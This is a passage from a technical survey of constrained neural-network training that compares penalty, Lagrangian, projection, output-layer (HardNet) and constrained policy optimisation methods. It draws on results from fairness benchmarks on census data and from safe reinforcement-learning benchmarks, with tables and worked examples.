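Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough, and that penalties suit soft preferences better than constraints do. A developer who wants a chatbot to give shorter answers, for example, may have no particular length in mind. A strict limit would then treat answers of 200 and 201 words quite differently for no reason.

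Penalties also work well when the true multipliers are small. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) finds that small multipliers are common in large samples for two standard statistical methods. With a quadratic penalty ρg², the remaining violation is roughly λ/(2ρ), so a multiplier of 0.01 and a coefficient of 1 leave a violation of 0.005. According to the paper, the argument may fail in deep learning, where a model can have far more parameters than there are observations.

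Early results with deep networks often favoured penalties. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) reported in *Constrained Deep Networks* that the theoretical advantages of Lagrangian methods had not appeared in practice for deep convolutional networks, a common type of image model. In one earlier study of image segmentation (outlining objects in images), a quadratic penalty on violations substantially outperformed a Lagrangian method. Penalties also gave better results in a study of human pose estimation. Kervadec and colleagues attributed this to the computation needed to update the multipliers and the instability from alternating these updates with noisy gradient steps.

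Their own experiments included outlining the prostate in medical scans, scored from 0 to 1 by overlap with the correct region. With a single constraint on the region's size, the standard Lagrangian scored 0.752. A variant whose multipliers could only rise scored 0.790, and the penalty did about as well. With several competing constraints, the penalty and both Lagrangian methods scored zero. The variant's multipliers for one constraint had reached an average of 350 million. A third approach, which starts correcting the model before it reaches a limit, scored 0.813.

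The Lagrangian methods slowed training by nearly 25%, compared with at most 5% for penalties, because updating the multipliers required an extra pass over the training set. Ramirez and colleagues measured much smaller overheads, which are typical when the constraint values take little compute to calculate or are already available from the ordinary training pass.

None of the Lagrangian methods that Kervadec and colleagues tested used PI control or the augmented Lagrangian, and newer results suggest that this omission matters. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* compared three methods on fitting an increasing function to 100 noisy points. Each method had 100 random starts, and a run succeeded if the fitted function never decreased. A linear penalty on violations succeeded only twice, even though its coefficient rose during training. The plain Lagrangian also succeeded twice, with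 larger violations on average. The augmented Lagrangian succeeded 73 times, with almost the same fitting error. *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (Lavado, Soares and Micheletti, 2023) also reports higher accuracy and smaller violations with an augmented Lagrangian than with fixed coefficients on three image datasets.

Penalising only violations is not always better than a fixed penalty. Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, trained a network to classify MNIST digits and to reconstruct each image to within a set error. They compared fixed penalties with a linear penalty on violations. The linear penalty's coefficient grew by 1% after each of 250 passes through the data, or about twelvefold in total.

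| Penalty | Test accuracy (%) | Test images within the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 97.7 | 18.0 |
| Fixed at 100 | 97.1 | 68.6 |
| Fixed at 1,000 | 95.5 | 82.5 |
| Growing from 10 | 97.3 | 53.4 |
| Growing from 100 | 96.5 | 73.8 |
| Growing from 1,000 | 94.9 | 74.3 |

The growing penalty was less sensitive to its starting value, as Lanzillotta and colleagues emphasise. But the fixed penalty of 1,000 beat the penalty that grew from 1,000 on both measures. On the training images, the two met the limit about equally often, at 85% and 84%. The fixed penalty probably did better on new images because it kept reducing the error after an image had met the limit, which left a margin.

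Lanzillotta and colleagues used the linear penalty because the quadratic one was less stable in preliminary tests. The quadratic penalty also tended to leave small violations on all the images, whereas the linear one removed them completely on many.

### A benchmark on census data

The most direct comparison on real fairness data comes from Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. They used US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The first task covered 17,917 people in Oklahoma, divided into white and non-white groups whose average losses could differ by at most 0.005. The second used data from Virginia and five groups based on marital status. Each group's average loss had to stay within 0.05 of the mean across groups.

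They compared four constrained algorithms:

- ALM is a stochastic version of the augmented Lagrangian method.
- SSL-ALM adds a term to ALM that keeps the parameters close to a running average of their past values.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss and respects a linear approximation of the constraints.
- Switching Subgradient takes a step to reduce the loss if the measured violation is within a tolerance, and otherwise takes a step to reduce the violation.

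Only ALM and SSL-ALM use multipliers, so the benchmark compares penalties with constrained training in general. The baselines for the first task were ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and SGD with a fixed penalty that encourages similar accuracy in both groups, taken from the Fairret software library.

The table gives test results for the first task, averaged over ten runs, and lower is better throughout. Independence and separation measure departures from demographic parity and equalized odds. Sufficiency compares, across groups, how often people with the same prediction are high earners. The last column measures the distance between the groups' distributions of predicted scores.

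| Method | Error (%) | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Score distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 20.9 | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 0.183 |
| SGD with Fairret penalty | 21.1 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| ALM | 24.4 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.158 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3 | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 | 0.170 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.161 |
| Switching Subgradient | 21.2 | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 | 0.018 |

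Kliachkin and colleagues consider ALM and SSL-ALM the best compromise. The test results support this for SSL-ALM, which improved on ordinary SGD on all four fairness measures but raised the error by 1.4 points. ALM is harder to recommend because its sufficiency score rose from 0.057 on the training data to 0.221 on the test data. Switching Subgradient had the smallest score distance, but mainly because it gave most people scores near the middle and fitted the data poorly.

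The fairness measures improved only modestly, partly because training did not constrain them directly. It constrained the difference in average loss between groups, and two groups can have equal average losses but quite different rates of positive predictions.

The comparison with Fairret also depends on the coefficient. Kliachkin and colleagues chose 3, which put constraint satisfaction first and gave a validation loss of 0.539 with an average violation of 0.004. A coefficient of 1 gave a loss of 0.406 and a violation of 0.010. ALM had a loss of 0.445 and a violation of 0.007, but its violation varied so much between measurements that the difference from 0.010 means little.

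For the second task, the fixed penalty was a coefficient times the sum of the differences between each group's loss and the mean. These are the validation results after 60 seconds of training, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Loss | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty, coefficient 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty, coefficient 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Penalty, coefficient 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
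| SSL-ALM, four settings | 0.530–0.542 | 0.000 |
| Switching Subgradient, chosen setting | 0.519 | 0.001 |
| Stochastic Ghost, chosen setting | 0.587 | 0.007 |

With a coefficient of 0.4, the fixed penalty had the lowest loss of the methods that came within 0.001 of meeting the constraints. Kliachkin and colleagues call its performance comparable to that of the three constrained algorithms, but on the test data it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people.

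The loss was more sensitive to the penalty coefficient than to SSL-ALM's step sizes. Raising the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the loss by 0.075, while changing the step sizes by a factor of five changed it by at most 0.012. But the constrained algorithms needed tuning too. Kliachkin and colleagues tried 17 settings for Stochastic Ghost, nine for Switching Subgradient and four for SSL-ALM, compared with three non-zero coefficients for the penalty.

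Kliachkin and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, using a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The paper reports 194 parameters, but the connections between those two layers alone number 2,048. A network of either size is far too small to show which method works better for large models. The paper also notes that no existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for this kind of problem, in which the loss and constraints are non-convex and non-smooth and can only be estimated from samples.

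## Comparison with projection and other methods that keep the model feasible

Penalties and multipliers push a model towards the feasible set, but neither keeps it there during training. Projected gradient descent does. After each gradient step on the loss, it moves the parameters to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints:

θ ← proj(θ − α∇g₀(θ)).

Suppose we minimise (x − 3)² + (y − 1)² subject to x + y ≤ 2. At (1, 1) the gradient is (−4, 0), so a descent step of size 0.25 leads to (2, 1), which exceeds the limit by 1. Projection subtracts 0.5 from each coordinate to give the nearest allowed point, (1.5, 0.5). The next two rounds give (1.75, 0.25) and (1.875, 0.125), and each round halves the distance to the solution, (2, 0).

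The program doesn't store a multiplier, but the correction implies one. A Lagrangian step of the same size would subtract 0.25λ from each coordinate, so subtracting 0.5 corresponds to λ = 2, the true multiplier. Projection implicitly recomputes this value at every step, whereas gradient ascent builds it up over many steps.

Projection also solves the cosine problem. The condition sin x ≤ 0.6 allows x between 0 and 0.64. Gradient steps on cos x increase x until projection stops it at 0.64, the best feasible choice. This happens from every starting point except x = 0, where the gradient is zero.

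### When projection is cheap

A few kinds of set have simple formulas:

- For limits on individual parameters, clip each one. Resetting negative multipliers to zero is a projection of this kind.
- For a limit on the length of the parameter vector, rescale it. With a limit of 1, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8).
- For one linear inequality aᵀθ ≤ b, subtract a · max(0, aᵀθ − b)/‖a‖².

With several linear inequalities, the nearest feasible point generally has no closed-form expression (Min and Azizan, 2024, *HardNet*), so a program has to find it by solving a small optimisation problem.

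A fairness or safety requirement limits a network's behaviour, and no formula converts that limit into a simple set of allowed weights. Projection would have to find the nearest weights that satisfy the requirement, which is another non-convex constrained problem, at every training step. Even checking whether one network is fair can take a pass over the whole dataset. Cotter and colleagues conclude that such complex constraints nearly rule out projection.

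The nearest point may not be unique either. If the model is f(x) = w₁w₂x and the requirement is w₁w₂ ≥ 1, then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both nearest to (0, 0).

### Layers that correct each output

A network's outputs are often easier to project than its weights. *HardNet* adds a final layer that corrects any output violating a linear constraint. If the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, the layer changes (3, 5) to (4, 4).

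The layer can enforce several constraints of the form b_l ≤ Ay ≤ b_u, where A and the bounds may depend on the input. It changes the network's output f to

y = f + A⁺[max(0, b_l − Af) − max(0, Af − b_u)],

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. This moves each violated quantity to its bound and leaves the others unchanged. With the limits y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, for example, (2, −2) becomes (1, −1), because the sum has to stay at 0. The nearest allowed point would be (1, −2), so this is not a true projection, but it needs no solver.

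The layer's output satisfies the constraints on every input, including inputs unlike the training data, provided that each input has at least one allowed output and the rows of A are linearly independent. The second condition limits the number of inequalities to twice the number of outputs. Min and Azizan also prove that a network with this layer can still approximate any function that obeys the constraints.

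One of their experiments trained a controller to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles:

| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 256 |
| Quadratic penalty on violations | 480 | 6.9 | 255 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 370 |
| Correcting an existing controller | 948 | 0 | none |

The last method makes the smallest safe change to an existing controller's action at each moment. Both it and HardNet avoided every violation, but HardNet, which trains the network with the layer in place, had a 45% lower cost. In another test, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints. HardNet met every constraint and came within 1.3% of a conventional solver's objective value, but took 17 times as long to train as a plain network. None of the baselines used multipliers.

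For nonlinear convex constraints, the layer has to run a solver on each input. *FSNet* (2025) instead uses gradient descent to reduce the output's constraint violation. If a feasible output exists and the paper's other assumptions hold, the violation shrinks exponentially, but a small violation may remain after a finite number of steps.

No such layer can enforce the four-fifths rule or a limit on a chatbot's average harm rate, because these depend on outputs for many inputs and the layer handles one input at a time. Nor can it limit the harm of each chatbot answer separately, because nobody has a linear formula that separates harmful from harmless text.

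### Constrained policy optimisation

In reinforcement learning, a limit on expected cost applies to the whole policy, so correcting single actions is not enough. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, build the limit into each update instead. Their method, CPO, finds the parameter change Δ that solves

maximise pᵀΔ subject to v + qᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here p and q are the gradients of reward and cost, and v is the current violation, which is negative if there is slack. The matrix H gives a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The last condition therefore keeps the new policy in a "trust region" around the old one, where the linear approximations are reasonably accurate. CPO solves for new multipliers at every update, so they do not lag behind the violation.

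*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) presents PCPO, which first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, then projects the result onto the linearised cost constraint.

Suppose H is the identity matrix, δ = 0.5, p = (2, 1) and q = (1, 0). The trust region is then a circle of radius 1, and only the first coordinate affects the cost.

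| Current policy | CPO step | PCPO step |
|---|---|---|
| Slack of 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.45) |
| Violation of 1.5 | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, 0.45) |

When the constraint has slack, CPO gains more reward than PCPO because it considers both conditions together. With the large violation, no step inside the circle restores feasibility, so CPO ignores reward and takes the longest step it can to reduce cost. PCPO leaves the circle and removes the whole violation, at least under the linear approximation.

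If the current policy is feasible, both papers guarantee that the next policy's expected cost exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one action. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the guarantee is empty in this case.

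Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots against a primal-dual method with the same kind of trust region. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the primal-dual method often overshot or overcorrected during training. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations for the simplest robot but could greatly reduce its reward. Yang and colleagues reported that, averaged over four tasks, PCPO violated constraints less than a third as much as earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward.

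### Sequential quadratic programming and switching subgradients

CPO resembles sequential quadratic programming (SQP), a general method that repeatedly replaces the objective with a quadratic approximation and the constraints with linear ones. In the cosine problem, suppose each step d minimises −d sin x + d²/2 subject to

sin x − 0.6 + d cos x ≤ 0.

From x = 0.5, the first two steps lead to 0.637 and 0.6435, the second of which matches the solution to four digits. But from π/2, the linearised constraint becomes 0.4 ≤ 0, which no step can satisfy. The Stochastic Ghost algorithm, from the census-data benchmark, avoids this failure by relaxing the linearised constraints until they have a solution.

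SQP needs a separate gradient for every constraint, whereas a Lagrangian method needs only the gradient of one weighted sum. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 100 constraints, the separate gradients contain 800 billion numbers per step. Ramirez and colleagues therefore recommend SQP for problems of moderate size. Noisy constraints narrow the choice further, since only three of the recent algorithms that Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed handle inequality constraints that must be estimated from samples.

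One of the three is the switching subgradient method from the same benchmark, which reduces the loss only while the violation is within a tolerance. *First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization* (2022) proves that the classic version finds a nearly feasible and nearly optimal solution if the loss and constraint functions are strongly convex. For x² subject to x ≥ 1, with a step size of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, x climbs from 0 to 1 in ten steps, then cycles through 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Each cycle has two constraint steps and one loss step, and this ratio equals the multiplier, 2.

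The method stores no multipliers and uses only one gradient per step, but the constraint value keeps moving above and below its limit unless the step size shrinks. The version in *humancompatible.train* (2025) allows different step sizes for the loss and the constraint. When there are several constraints, *A switching proximal gradient method for constrained difference-of-convex optimization problems* (2026) uses a constraint with the largest violation for each constraint step, which avoids projecting onto the set of points that satisfy all the constraints.

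### Adjusting a finished model

A developer can also leave training unchanged and adjust the decision thresholds afterwards. Suppose a hiring model accepts 20% of group A but only 15% of the 200 applicants from group B. Lowering B's threshold enough to accept two more applicants raises B's rate to 16%, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

Setting a separate threshold for each group after training takes almost no computation and works with any model that produces scores. Having only one threshold per group leaves little room to overfit, and Cotter and colleagues note that correction after training can improve generalisation in certain applications. However, the system must know each applicant's group when it makes a decision, and it treats people with the same score differently. The method also cannot improve the scores themselves, and in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments it sometimes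 caused more errors than game-based training at a similar disparity.

### From Safety Gym to current benchmarks

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym and used it to compare CPO with simple Lagrangian methods, which add multipliers to the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO. They trained three kinds of robot on 18 tasks, with three random seeds per task and a cost limit of 25 per run. The table averages the final results over all tasks, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. "Excess cost" counts only cost above the limit.

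| Method | Reward | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed at least 97% but lost most of the reward. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's average reward was zero, so it limited the cost without making progress on the task.

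Ray and colleagues attribute their result to approximation errors in CPO and acknowledge that it contradicts the earlier paper, of which Achiam was also the lead author. They left out a component of the original CPO that predicted unsafe states, and they tuned every method by hand, so a better-tuned CPO might have done better.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve methods on nine tasks from the newer Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with five seeds each. The trust-region methods included C-TRPO (introduced in *Embedding Safety into RL*, 2024), which builds its trust regions entirely inside the safe set.

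CSPO combines a multiplier with an idea from projection. The shortest step to the boundary of a linearised constraint has length g/‖∇g‖, where g is the violation and ‖∇g‖ is the slope, so a given violation needs a smaller correction where the constraint is steep. While the model violates the constraint, CSPO adds αg/‖∇g‖² to the multiplier, where α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 1 and a violation of 0.2, this adds 0.05 if the slope is 2 and 0.8 if the slope is 0.5.

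Each cell below gives reward, then cost, for seven of the tasks. The limit is again 25.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| CarButton | 0.5 / 25.8 | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.7 / 34.8 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
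| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CPO and C-TRPO each exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks (bottom rows), by up to 10 points. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on two, by less than 2 points. This agrees with the Safety Gym result, but CPO did much better than it did there. The simple Lagrangian method was also less reliable on Hopper, where its reward was far lower and varied widely between seeds. PCPO earned 12–43% less reward than CPO on Ant, Humanoid, Hopper and PointGoal, whereas Yang and colleagues had found that it earned more than CPO on other tasks.

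CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks. However, Belouadah and colleagues were testing their own method, and they chose one value of α for the walking and running tasks and another for navigation.

### Choosing between the approaches

Ramirez and colleagues recommend projection or a special layer wherever the constraints have a suitable structure. For large networks whose constraints lack such structure, they suggest starting with a primal-dual method.

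| Method | What it guarantees | When the guarantee applies | Structure it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | no set constraint level | never, unless the coefficient happens to suit the problem | useful gradients | ordinary training, repeated for each coefficient |
| Saddle-point method | approximate feasibility on average over a mixture, given low regret | at the end of training | measurable constraints, and gradients or proxies for the model player | one multiplier per constraint, often a few per cent more time, and some tuning |
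| Projection of the weights | exact feasibility | during training and at the end | a set of weights with an easily computed nearest point | little for clipping or rescaling, but impractical for most limits on behaviour |
| Output layer (HardNet) | exact feasibility of each output | on every output, including new inputs | known linear constraints on single outputs | 1.4 to 17 times the training time of a plain network in the tests above |
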